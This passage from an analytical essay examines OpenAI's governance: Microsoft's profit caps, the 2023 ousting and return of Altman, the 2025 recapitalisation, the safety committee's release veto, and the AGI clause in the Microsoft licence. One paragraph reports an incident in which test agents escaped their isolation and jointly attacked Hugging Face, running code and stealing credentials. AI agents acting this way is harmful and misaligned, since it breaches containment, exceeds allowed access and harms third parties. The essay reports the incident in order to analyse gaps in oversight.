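Later investors negotiated their own caps. According to the court ruling on FindLaw, Microsoft's first $1 billion could return up to $20 billion, the $2 billion it invested in 2021 up to $12 billion, and the $10 billion it agreed to invest in January 2023 up to $60 billion. The multiples fell from 20 to 6, as OpenAI had said it expected. The three caps add up to $92 billion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports the same figure from Microsoft's planning documents. Microsoft evidently planned on the maximum return, although its chief executive, Satya Nadella,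 testified that the return could just as easily have been zero.

The $60 billion cap also rose by 20 per cent a year from January 2025. Four increases would take it to about $124 billion, and a stake worth less than the cap could reach it only by growing faster than 20 per cent a year.

The cap for all investors in the partnership combined was "north of $250 billion". Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told colleagues in 2019 that it was larger than 90 per cent of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to make its real money from selling cloud computing, which the cap did not cover.

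The profit cap would have mattered a great deal if OpenAI had come to dominate the economy, the case its founders worried about, but it did little to reduce ordinary commercial pressure. Mira Murati testified that in 2022, when she was a vice president, Altman told her OpenAI had to reach $100 million in revenue to keep Microsoft investing.

### Five days in November 2023

By then the nonprofit had six directors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three came from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur. Any four directors could dismiss the chief executive without an investor's consent. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert, told the jury that a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive who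 is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley decided to dismiss Altman. On the evening of Thursday 16 November they told Murati, by then chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive. At noon California time the next day, they told Altman and published a short statement that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman as a director, and he quit the company within hours. Murati had told Microsoft of the decision 10 to 15 minutes before Altman learned of it.

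The board gave no examples, but witnesses later gave some in testimony. Toner and McCauley had found out about the launch of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. Altman answered that ChatGPT was a research preview of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. McCauley described lies, resistance to oversight, and complaints from senior staff, and said the board doubted it could trust what Altman told it. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes recorded evidence in which Murati said Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite".

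Early on Saturday Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". By that evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, and Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and members of their team. Nadella later estimated the cost of taking on OpenAI's staff at roughly $25 billion, including the value of the stakes they would give up.

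On Monday almost all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

Altman spent Tuesday negotiating his return and asked Microsoft's executives what they thought of possible directors. According to unredacted messages that GeekWire published, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, opposed Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, with a "strong, strong no". Nadella opposed both her and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their links to competitors, and neither joined the board.

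Late that night OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a three-person board made up of D'Angelo, Bret Taylor (a software executive) and Larry Summers (a former US Treasury secretary). Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. The outgoing directors won some concessions. Altman stayed off the board until 2024 and had to accept an investigation into his conduct, and D'Angelo, who had helped dismiss him, kept his seat.

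### How Microsoft pressed a board it could not vote on

Microsoft's veto over major decisions did not cover the dismissal, so its influence came from supplying OpenAI with computing and money. Under a 2019 agreement, it was the exclusive supplier of cloud computing to both the nonprofit and the for-profit. Musk's complaint, which HackerNoon's *Microsoft's Shadow Looms Over OpenAI* reproduces, alleges that Microsoft had also paid only a fraction of the $13 billion it had promised. The messages that GeekWire describes contain no threat to withhold computing or money, but the directors would have known that Microsoft might do so.

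Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's technology, which the two companies had widened with each large investment. Nadella testified that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and that he had wanted to secure access to what it produced, according to another GeekWire report. During the crisis he told an interviewer, "We have all the IP rights and all the capability." The American Bazaar reported that he said in court he had only meant to reassure customers that their products would keep working. That is probably true, but the statement was reassuring because Microsoft could carry on without OpenAI. The AGI clause restricted Microsoft's rights only over future systems, so it did not help the board in 2023.

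Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology made its job offer much stronger. Microsoft could have had OpenAI's staff working on that technology again within weeks, using Microsoft's computers, whereas DeepMind's researchers would have had to leave their code and models behind. The OpenAI employees' threat to resign was believable because they would have lost so little by leaving.

Nadella testified that hiring OpenAI's staff was "definitely not my preferred thing" and that the worst outcome would have been losing them to a competitor. Courthouse News quotes him as saying, "We wanted to hang on to the band." But an offer can put pressure on a board even if the company making it hopes nobody will accept.

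Nadella's influence over the new board was large but incomplete. He argued in court that Altman had started the discussion and, correctly as a matter of law, that the directors could have ignored Microsoft's views. Summers got a seat even though Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called him "too risky". But OpenAI later appointed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, and gave Microsoft a non-voting observer at board meetings. Meyer (2023), in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, judged that Microsoft had done very well out of the affair. It had kept its partner and avoided a $25 billion bill.

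### Did the structure fail, or did the board?

Aprill and her co-authors suggest that Altman had gathered so much power in the company and in Silicon Valley that "he was in charge and not the board". If so, the 2019 design is largely to blame. It protected the directors from investors' votes but did nothing to retain the staff, who owned stakes in a company that investors were valuing at $80 billion to $90 billion. Aprill and her co-authors also write that the protest letter might have meant more if its signatories had not had an interest in cashing in on their stakes. Loyalty to Altman probably mattered too, and outsiders cannot separate the two motives.

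The nonprofit was also weak as an organisation. Nadella testified that he knew of no full-time employees there before March 2026. Directors without their own staff had to learn about the company largely from the chief executive they were supposed to supervise.

The case against OpenAI's directors starts from the fact that nobody overruled them. Alphabet could have dismissed DeepMind's board by a shareholder vote, but Altman got his job back only because OpenAI's directors agreed to it. They had prepared badly. They gave their first interim chief executive less than a day's notice, appointed a second within three days, and surprised Microsoft, which supplied their computers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called it "amateur city" and said he never got a specific explanation. MacLellan (2023) also wrote that the board had apparently bungled the dismissal.

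The board's secrecy before the dismissal was defensible, because directors who think a chief executive is misleading them cannot safely consult the people who report to him. Their silence afterwards is much harder to defend. McCauley testified that the board heard Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". The employees had that account and one vague sentence from the board. Murati had serious complaints of her own, and if she and other senior staff had made them public that weekend, fewer people might have signed the letter.

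The directors' mistakes probably explain why they gave in within five days. But a better-prepared board would have faced the same choice if most of the staff had still wanted Altman back. If it had refused to reinstate him, it would have kept legal control of OpenAI, but the people who could build its next models would have gone to work for Microsoft, where no nonprofit would oversee them. A director who cared only about the mission could reasonably have thought that outcome worse than reinstating him.

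A promise by Microsoft not to recruit OpenAI's employees would have helped somewhat, though they could still have gone to Google or started a new company. A narrower licence would have helped more, because the staff could not have continued the same work at Microsoft. But OpenAI would have had to ask for that licence while asking Microsoft for billions of dollars.

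## Converting the structure: OpenAI's 2025 recapitalisation and the nonprofit's remaining powers

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own shares in the PBC, hire a leadership team and fund charitable work in health care, education and science. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the plan would have left the nonprofit with no more say than any other minority shareholder.

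OpenAI needed enormous sums for computing, and ordinary shares are easier to sell than interests with capped returns. The conversion plan did not specify what would happen to the profit caps. Press reports in January 2025 put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion. That was 19 per cent of the company at its last valuation of $157 billion, or 9 per cent at the $340 billion valuation it was then seeking.

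### The objections and the change of plan

Not For Private Gain set out the main legal objection in *An Open Letter* in April 2025. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation gives its purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the letter stressed that building AGI is not itself the mission. A charity that existed to build AGI could easily justify giving up control in return for the money to build it, but if the charity exists to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, control over AGI is its most valuable asset and shares are a poor substitute.

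On 9 April a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations also petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition rested on "serious misconceptions". The consumer group Public Citizen argued in a *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that the whole enterprise had been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, and it opposed a later plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake.

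The attorneys general had authority to act on these complaints because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review on 9 October 2024, when the first news of a conversion appeared. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. Under Delaware law she represents a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

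On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC. Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, acknowledged that the company changed the plan in discussion with the two states, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

OpenAI may also have wanted to fend off a hostile takeover by Elon Musk. Not For Private Gain recounts a February Financial Times report that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit for that purpose. Such rights can protect existing directors from a buyer who wants to replace them, as well as protecting the public from investors. Both explanations could be true, but the attorneys general's role in the change is better documented.

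The agreement governing the old company had put the mission first. Under the May plan, the new company would be a PBC, whose directors by default only have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. In a letter that month, Not For Private Gain warned that the mission's priority would disappear unless OpenAI wrote it into the new company's certificate. The attorneys general spent the next five months negotiating over this and other conditions.

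### The October 2025 settlement

OpenAI and California signed a memorandum of understanding on 27 October 2025, and Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day. Delaware approved OpenAI Group PBC's certificate of incorporation that morning, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

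The recapitalisation turned the old capped interests into ordinary shares. The Foundation received 26 per cent, worth about $130 billion, which implies the whole company was worth $500 billion. Microsoft received 27 per cent, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reports. That left about 47 per cent for employees and other investors.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price increases "greater than tenfold after 15 years", according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant would bring. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant rewards the Foundation for speed when caution might serve the public better, but it reads the condition as a tenfold rise at any time *within* 15 years. If OpenAI will instead compare the prices only at the end of the period, delaying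 a risky model by a few months would cost the Foundation much less.

The Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N common stock, which gives it the right to appoint all of OpenAI Group's directors. This right does not depend on how much of the company the Foundation owns, so it keeps the right even if its stake shrinks when OpenAI sells new shares to investors.

### Appointing and removing directors

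Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. It can also remove them, but "sole" applies only to appointments. According to Not For Private Gain, the certificate also lets shareholders remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote.

This was a concession to investors, because in Delaware only the class that elects a director can normally remove that director without cause. The power is hard to use for now. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26 per cent against a removal, the other shareholders need 66.7 of their 74 per cent, or about nine-tenths of their votes. If they succeeded, they could remove three of the nine directors who were in office in September 2026, and would have to wait a year to remove more.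 The Foundation would then choose the replacements.

Shareholders could still vote to remove a director they considered too cautious, and a director who knows this may be less willing to annoy them. But Microsoft could not remove a director alone, and the Foundation can dismiss any director by a vote of its own board.

The investors cannot take away the Class N rights, because the Foundation must approve in writing any change to the certificate or bylaws that specifically harms them. It must also approve in writing any new Class N shares and most new shares that carry votes in director elections. OpenAI Group can, however, issue Class B shares in an acquisition without this approval. Since only the Foundation appoints directors, Class B votes presumably count only towards removing them. The Foundation must also approve a sale of the company or of its material assets.

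The Foundation's board could give up the Class N rights. The California Department of Justice's memorandum leaves that decision to the board and requires no special majority. If the usual majority rule applies, six of the Foundation's 11 directors could surrender control of OpenAI. The board would have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to reduce the rights or sell control of the company. The notice would give him time to go to court, but he has no veto.

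### The power to stop a release

The Safety and Security Committee is a small group of the Foundation's directors that oversees how OpenAI develops and releases its models. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a release, even if the model has passed OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Kolter is not allowed to be a director of OpenAI Group, but he can attend all its board and committee meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

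The nonprofit's board defined the committee's authority in a written resolution of 15 September 2024. The memorandum then required a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security matters. OpenAI has published neither the resolution nor the contract, so outsiders do not know which decisions count as safety matters.

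Nearly the same people control both parties to the contract, so they could agree to weaken it, as with the invented companies Harbour and Lantern. They would have to send any material amendment to California's attorney general and warn him before materially changing the committee's authority, but they would not need his permission for every change. They would need his permission to abolish the committee's power to halt releases, because OpenAI promised California that the committee would keep that power, and the memorandum can end only if both sides consent in writing. The need for outside consent puts the committee in a much stronger position than any of Google's internal councils.

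At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) treats this as encouraging, though Kolter gave few details of when or why the committee acted. By comparison, nobody has reported any decision by DeepMind's ethics board.

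A veto on releases is less useful against failures during internal testing, such as one at OpenAI that summer. In a test of hacking skills, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, running code on its servers and stealing internal credentials. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI realised that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

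The models were still in development, so there was no release for the committee to stop. Its authority also covers development, and it could have demanded stricter isolation if it had known about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation, but has not said whether anyone informed the committee before the attack.

That depends partly on staff. The committee's members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain could find no evidence that anyone worked for them full time. The Foundation's new staff mostly worked on giving away money, and it had no chief executive. Under the memorandum, OpenAI Group must supply the Foundation with reasonable services, technology and employees free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two sides disagree. The Foundation could demand a team of engineers to check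 safety claims for the committee, but there is no public sign that it has.

When asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, Taylor called it a "grantmaking organization" and described OpenAI Group as the part that "ensures safety". He was answering a narrow question about research, so the remark may not show how he sees the committee. The description is still odd, because the nonprofit's most important legal power is to overrule the company on safety.

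### Mission before profit on safety questions

OpenAI Group's certificate requires its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. On all other questions, they balance the mission against profit, as the ordinary rule for PBCs requires.

Suppose tests suggest that a new model could help criminals break into hospital networks, and a three-month delay to fix it would cost $2 billion in sales. The directors must ignore the $2 billion when deciding whether to delay the release. But when deciding whether to lobby against a new AI law, they may consider how much the law would cost shareholders, even if it would make AI safer. Not For Private Gain gives lobbying as an example of a decision that the rule does not explicitly cover.

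The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on who decides what counts as a safety issue. OpenAI Group's directors will often decide first, and they could treat the timing of a release as a commercial matter. The certificate makes this harder by applying the rule to every action and decision of the Safety and Security Committee, so the committee can bring a question under the rule by taking it up.

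The rule appears in Article III of the certificate, which also states the mission. Changing the rule would require OpenAI Group's board to propose an amendment, holders of a majority of the voting shares to approve it, and the Foundation to consent in writing. Investors therefore cannot remove the rule alone, however many shares they buy. The Foundation would also have to give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in the mission.

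OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, is broader but easier to ignore. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes its statement that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The Charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, another safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The attorneys general required OpenAI Group to publish the Charter and use its principles. But the commitment to help a competing project is not in the certificate, and Not For Private Gain argues that it would have to be there to bind the company legally.

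### Two boards with nearly the same members

When the recapitalisation closed, every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. The Foundation's board could dismiss the Group's directors, but most of the people it could dismiss were its own members.

This overlap does less harm on safety questions, where the directors have the same duty in both roles. It does more harm when the two organisations' interests differ, for example over the terms of a sale or how many employees OpenAI Group should lend to the Foundation, because each dual director then has to act for both sides. The attorneys general required annual training on these duties, but OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer helps to provide it.

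They also gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who sat only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026, OpenAI added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both banks are OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors then on the Foundation's board as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

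The second independent seat went to Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the company, calls the appointment the bare minimum and suggests it was a public relations move after the Hugging Face attack.

Christiano was a better choice than that view suggests, though it may be right about the timing. He has the technical expertise that the committee needs, and he did not join as a loyal supporter. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular.

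Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still also sit on OpenAI Group's board. The Foundation's board chooses its own members, so it could reduce the overlap at any time, and neither OpenAI Group nor its investors has a vote. The memorandum set a deadline for the second independent director but no minimum term, so what happens if Christiano resigns is open to dispute.

### Did the nonprofit keep control?

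The comparison below draws largely on Not For Private Gain's account of the three structures.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | December 2024 proposal | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the for-profit through a company it owned | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints all directors and must approve certain major decisions |
| Directors' duties | Mission before profit on everything | Balance mission and profit | Mission only on safety and security; balance on the rest |
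| Profit caps | Yes, with the excess going to the nonprofit | Not mentioned | None |
| Nonprofit's share | Reportedly about 2 per cent, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9 to 19 per cent | 26 per cent at closing, plus a warrant |
| Safety veto | Yes | No | Yes, through the Safety and Security Committee |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No special right |

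People who think the nonprofit kept control can point to more than its formal powers. Two state governments now have written promises from OpenAI, regular meetings with its leaders and a right to advance notice. Not For Private Gain suggests this may bring more supervision in practice than the old structure did, even though the attorneys general have less to supervise. The Foundation can also pay for its own experts, so its directors no longer have to rely on the chief executive for information, as they did in 2023.

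The strongest evidence on the other side is that the nonprofit no longer manages the business directly. It used to be able to give the for-profit orders on any subject. Now, except on safety and decisions that need its approval, it must persuade OpenAI Group's directors or replace them, which is a drastic step over a single disagreement. It also lost its special claim to govern AGI, and with it the option of keeping AGI off the market for the public's benefit. The nonprofit could still use its safety veto to hold AGI back, but only for safety reasons, and a worry that one company would gain too much economic power might not qualify.

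Robert Weissman of Public Citizen went further, and was quoted in the Philadelphia Inquirer in October 2025 calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no sign that it had ever made the company follow its values. This overstates the case, since the nonprofit's board had dismissed the chief executive two years earlier and Kolter later testified to the two formal delays. But the board reversed the dismissal within five days, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the delays cost the company. The committee has not yet been publicly tested by a case in which stopping a model would be very expensive.

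The financial terms are harder to judge because the nonprofit exchanged a claim on payouts above the investors' caps for a 26 per cent stake. Suppose, hypothetically, that the caps let investors collect $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI eventually paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $9 trillion under the caps, but would now receive $2.6 trillion. If OpenAI paid out only $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received almost nothing before, and would now receive $260 billion. The two arrangements are worth the same when total payouts *V*, in trillions of dollars, satisfy *V* − 1 = 0.26*V*, which gives about $1.35 trillion.

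These figures leave out the warrant, later dilution and the nonprofit's small stake below the caps. They still show that, compared with the capped structure, the Foundation is much richer if OpenAI becomes a very successful company but much poorer if OpenAI comes to dominate the economy, the outcome the caps were designed for. Microsoft gained immediately, since its 27 per cent stake was worth about $135 billion on paper, while its caps had totalled $92 billion before annual increases.

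Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, accused the attorneys general of arranging a hasty deal and said it could not excuse unlawful conduct. The jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed the case, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), so the trial did not settle whether Toberoff was right about the restructuring.

### New money and a planned stock market listing

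In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain calculates that, if all of the money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell from 26 per cent to 22.3 per cent, worth about $190 billion. The Foundation kept its right to appoint the board, but its protection against a shareholder vote to remove directors weakened slightly, because holders of about 86 per cent of the other shares could now remove them, down from 90 per cent.

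On 8 June OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed draft paperwork for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange. It said it had not decided when to go public and that some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company. In November Greg Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, said the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

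According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027. It is also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had sought $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it had hoped. Selling $20 billion in new shares would reduce the Foundation's stake only slightly, to about 22 per cent.

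A listing would not end the Class N rights by itself, since many listed companies have a special class of shares that controls the board. But companies often rewrite their certificates before they list, and investors may press OpenAI to drop terms that could delay a profitable model. The Foundation would have to approve any change that weakened its rights, and nine of the directors voting on it would also be responsible for making the offering succeed. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publicly confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contract will both survive the listing.

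## A licence that ended at AGI: the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, 2019 to 2026

Besides giving its nonprofit control of the business, OpenAI used its contract with Microsoft to withhold rights to AGI. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, its licence covered only technology that OpenAI developed before reaching AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened. The two companies have rewritten the contract several times since, and by April 2026 hardly any of Microsoft's rights still depended on AGI.

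### The 2019 licence

OpenAI chose to license its technology because it needed money for computing but did not want to become a product company. When it announced Microsoft's $1 billion investment in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) wrote that building a product "would mean changing our focus". It planned instead to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", and Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology.

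The 36-page contract, which contains a definition of AGI, became public only as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The clearest public description of how the exclusion worked had appeared earlier, on OpenAI's website. According to the website text that the technology news site VentureBeat quoted in November 2023, shortly before the board dismissed Altman, the nonprofit's six directors would determine when OpenAI had attained AGI, and such a system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft".

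Suppose OpenAI had released one model in 2027 and built a better one in 2028, and its board had declared only the newer one to be AGI. Microsoft could have kept selling the 2027 model, but it would have had no right to the 2028 model or its successors. OpenAI could have sold the newer models to other companies, shared them with governments or withheld them from the market.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI considers removing clause blocking Microsoft's access*, the Financial Times later reported that the companies had added the clause to keep AGI out of commercial use. The clause complemented the cap on investors' profits, which would not have limited what Microsoft earned by using AGI in its own business.

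The exclusion seems to have been a small concession for Microsoft. In early 2018 Harry Shum, who led its AI research, told colleagues that he had visited OpenAI the year before and "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI". Concern about Google changed Microsoft's mind about investing. In a June 2019 email, one of the court documents GeekWire reviewed, chief technology officer Kevin Scott said he had become "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training models. Microsoft wanted help catching up over the next few years, and rights to a technology that might be decades away were worth little to it.

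The clause had a gap, because Microsoft would still have had a licence to a model just short of AGI and could have tried to develop it further by itself, using its enormous computing resources. The contract seems to have dealt with this separately. According to The Decoder, it barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own until 2030, but the companies ended that restriction early when they rewrote the contract in October 2025.

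The more obvious problem was that OpenAI alone would decide a question worth billions of dollars to its largest investor. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that it was unusual for a board to decide something so specific, but he saw no legal obstacle. He expected a "big dispute" if OpenAI was sincere about its mission. He contrasted OpenAI with the Hershey Trust, which he said wholly owned its business and so had no minority shareholder who could object. He said Microsoft might have agreed to take whatever it got, but "that just doesn't sound like the way Microsoft would negotiate".

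### How the 2023 terms weakened the clause

Casey was right about Microsoft, though Microsoft objected in negotiations and never had to go to court. OpenAI needed more of Microsoft's money long before it expected to build AGI, so each new investment gave Microsoft a chance to ask for better terms. In February 2021, during talks over a second investment, Altman told Microsoft's team that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet" and that he wanted to make Microsoft "a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Microsoft invested again that March and in January 2023.

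Neither company has announced the 2023 terms. The Information described them in December 2024, partly from documents OpenAI had given investors, and *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the main passage. Under the reported terms, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

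This condition would have made it very hard for OpenAI to use the clause soon. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* notes that the company was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. A source also told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI.

The source's claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's website, which still said in November 2023 that the licence excluded AGI. GeekWire also writes that, before October 2025, a declaration by OpenAI's board would have cut Microsoft off from future models. The source may have been wrong or describing the practical effect of the profit test. If OpenAI could not meet the test before 2030, Microsoft would have had access to all of OpenAI's technology until then anyway.

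If The Information's report is accurate, the 2023 agreement took away much of the board's discretion. If the directors had concluded that a system was AGI and too dangerous for commercial use, Microsoft could have replied that its licence continued until the system could make about $100 billion. A dangerous system need not be profitable, so the test had little connection to the clause's original purpose.

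### The October 2025 agreement

By late 2024 OpenAI was discussing dropping the clause so that Microsoft would keep investing. Altman told a New York Times conference that OpenAI had not expected to become a product company or to need so much money, and that "if we knew those things, we would have picked a different structure."

Each company could put pressure on the other during the talks that followed. OpenAI's for-profit arm could not become a public benefit corporation without Microsoft's approval. New financing led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on completing the conversion by the end of 2025, so Microsoft could also hurt OpenAI by delaying.

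OpenAI had the power to declare AGI, which Fortune (2025) describes as a possible way for it to end or change Microsoft's rights. Fortune also mentions reports that Microsoft was worried about a premature declaration. This could have happened even if the contract required systems capable of making $100 billion, because that test depends on a prediction of future profits, and OpenAI could have made an optimistic one. Microsoft would then have had to contest the prediction while its own products relied on OpenAI's models.

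The companies signed a memorandum on 11 September 2025 that gave them 45 days to settle the details, and announced a new agreement on 28 October. As OpenAI (2025) summarised them, the terms that involved AGI were:

- OpenAI would declare AGI, and an independent expert panel would verify the declaration.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032. They would now include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".
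- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Until AGI, Microsoft's rights would remain exclusive, and its cloud service Azure would remain the only one offering OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other companies' software use the models.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, with the payments spread over a longer period than before.
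- Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power.

The second of these terms ended the original arrangement. Microsoft's licence would now cover AGI itself, at least through 2032, even if OpenAI's board wanted to reserve it for humanity. The companies have not explained what the safety guardrails are or who decides whether they are appropriate. The guardrails could be strict conditions on how Microsoft may use a powerful model, or only a general promise to be careful.

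GeekWire reported that the panel itself would now have to make any declaration of AGI, but OpenAI said it would make the declaration and the panel would verify it. If OpenAI's account is right, it could no longer settle the question alone, but it could still prevent a review by building AGI and not declaring it. Microsoft would then have kept its exclusive rights and its income.

OpenAI could also develop some products with other companies, sell API access to US national security agencies on any cloud, and release models whose weights anyone can download. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing and any claim to its consumer hardware. In return, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

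### Research IP and the limits on Microsoft's own AGI

The October agreement defines "research IP" as the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models and systems. The definition generally excludes architecture, weights, and the code for running and fine-tuning models, so Microsoft would keep its rights to those through 2032. But it includes models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use.

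This treatment of internal models preserved part of the 2019 exclusion, because OpenAI could still have kept an AGI from Microsoft by not selling it. Suppose the panel had verified AGI in 2028, ending Microsoft's rights to research IP. If OpenAI had then built a very capable system and used it only for its own research, Microsoft would have had rights to any product OpenAI released with the system's help, but not to the system itself.

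That would have been an expensive way to keep control. It would also have been odd from a safety point of view, because OpenAI would have had a contractual reason to use its most powerful system in secret, where customers and outside researchers could not examine it. It is also unclear what Microsoft would get if OpenAI later released a smaller model trained on the internal system's output. Microsoft would presumably get the smaller model, but perhaps not the methods used to make it.

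Until AGI or the end of 2030, the definition helps Microsoft, because its rights extend to models that OpenAI has not released. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release, but it has no authority over Microsoft, and the companies have not explained whether Microsoft would still have rights to the blocked model. The contract's safety guardrails may cover this case, but the public cannot check.

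The limits on computing power replaced an earlier ban on Microsoft's own AGI work. OpenAI described them as "significantly larger" than the systems used to train leading models at the time, though The Decoder calls them strict. By OpenAI's description, Microsoft could train larger models than any yet built, and the limits would have restricted it only as training runs grew. Neither company has published the figures.

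The limits also applied only if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property, so a model that Microsoft built entirely from its own research could be any size. The companies might easily have disagreed about which models were built that way, since Microsoft's engineers had spent years working with OpenAI's systems.

### What a declaration would have been worth

By all reports, OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue. If OpenAI earned a steady $50 billion a year (its 2025 revenue was more than $20 billion), it would owe Microsoft $10 billion a year. If those payments were due through 2030 but the panel verified AGI at the end of 2028, they would stop two years early under the October 2025 terms, saving OpenAI $20 billion. Under the terms announced in April 2026, OpenAI would save nothing, because the payments continue whether or not it achieves AGI.

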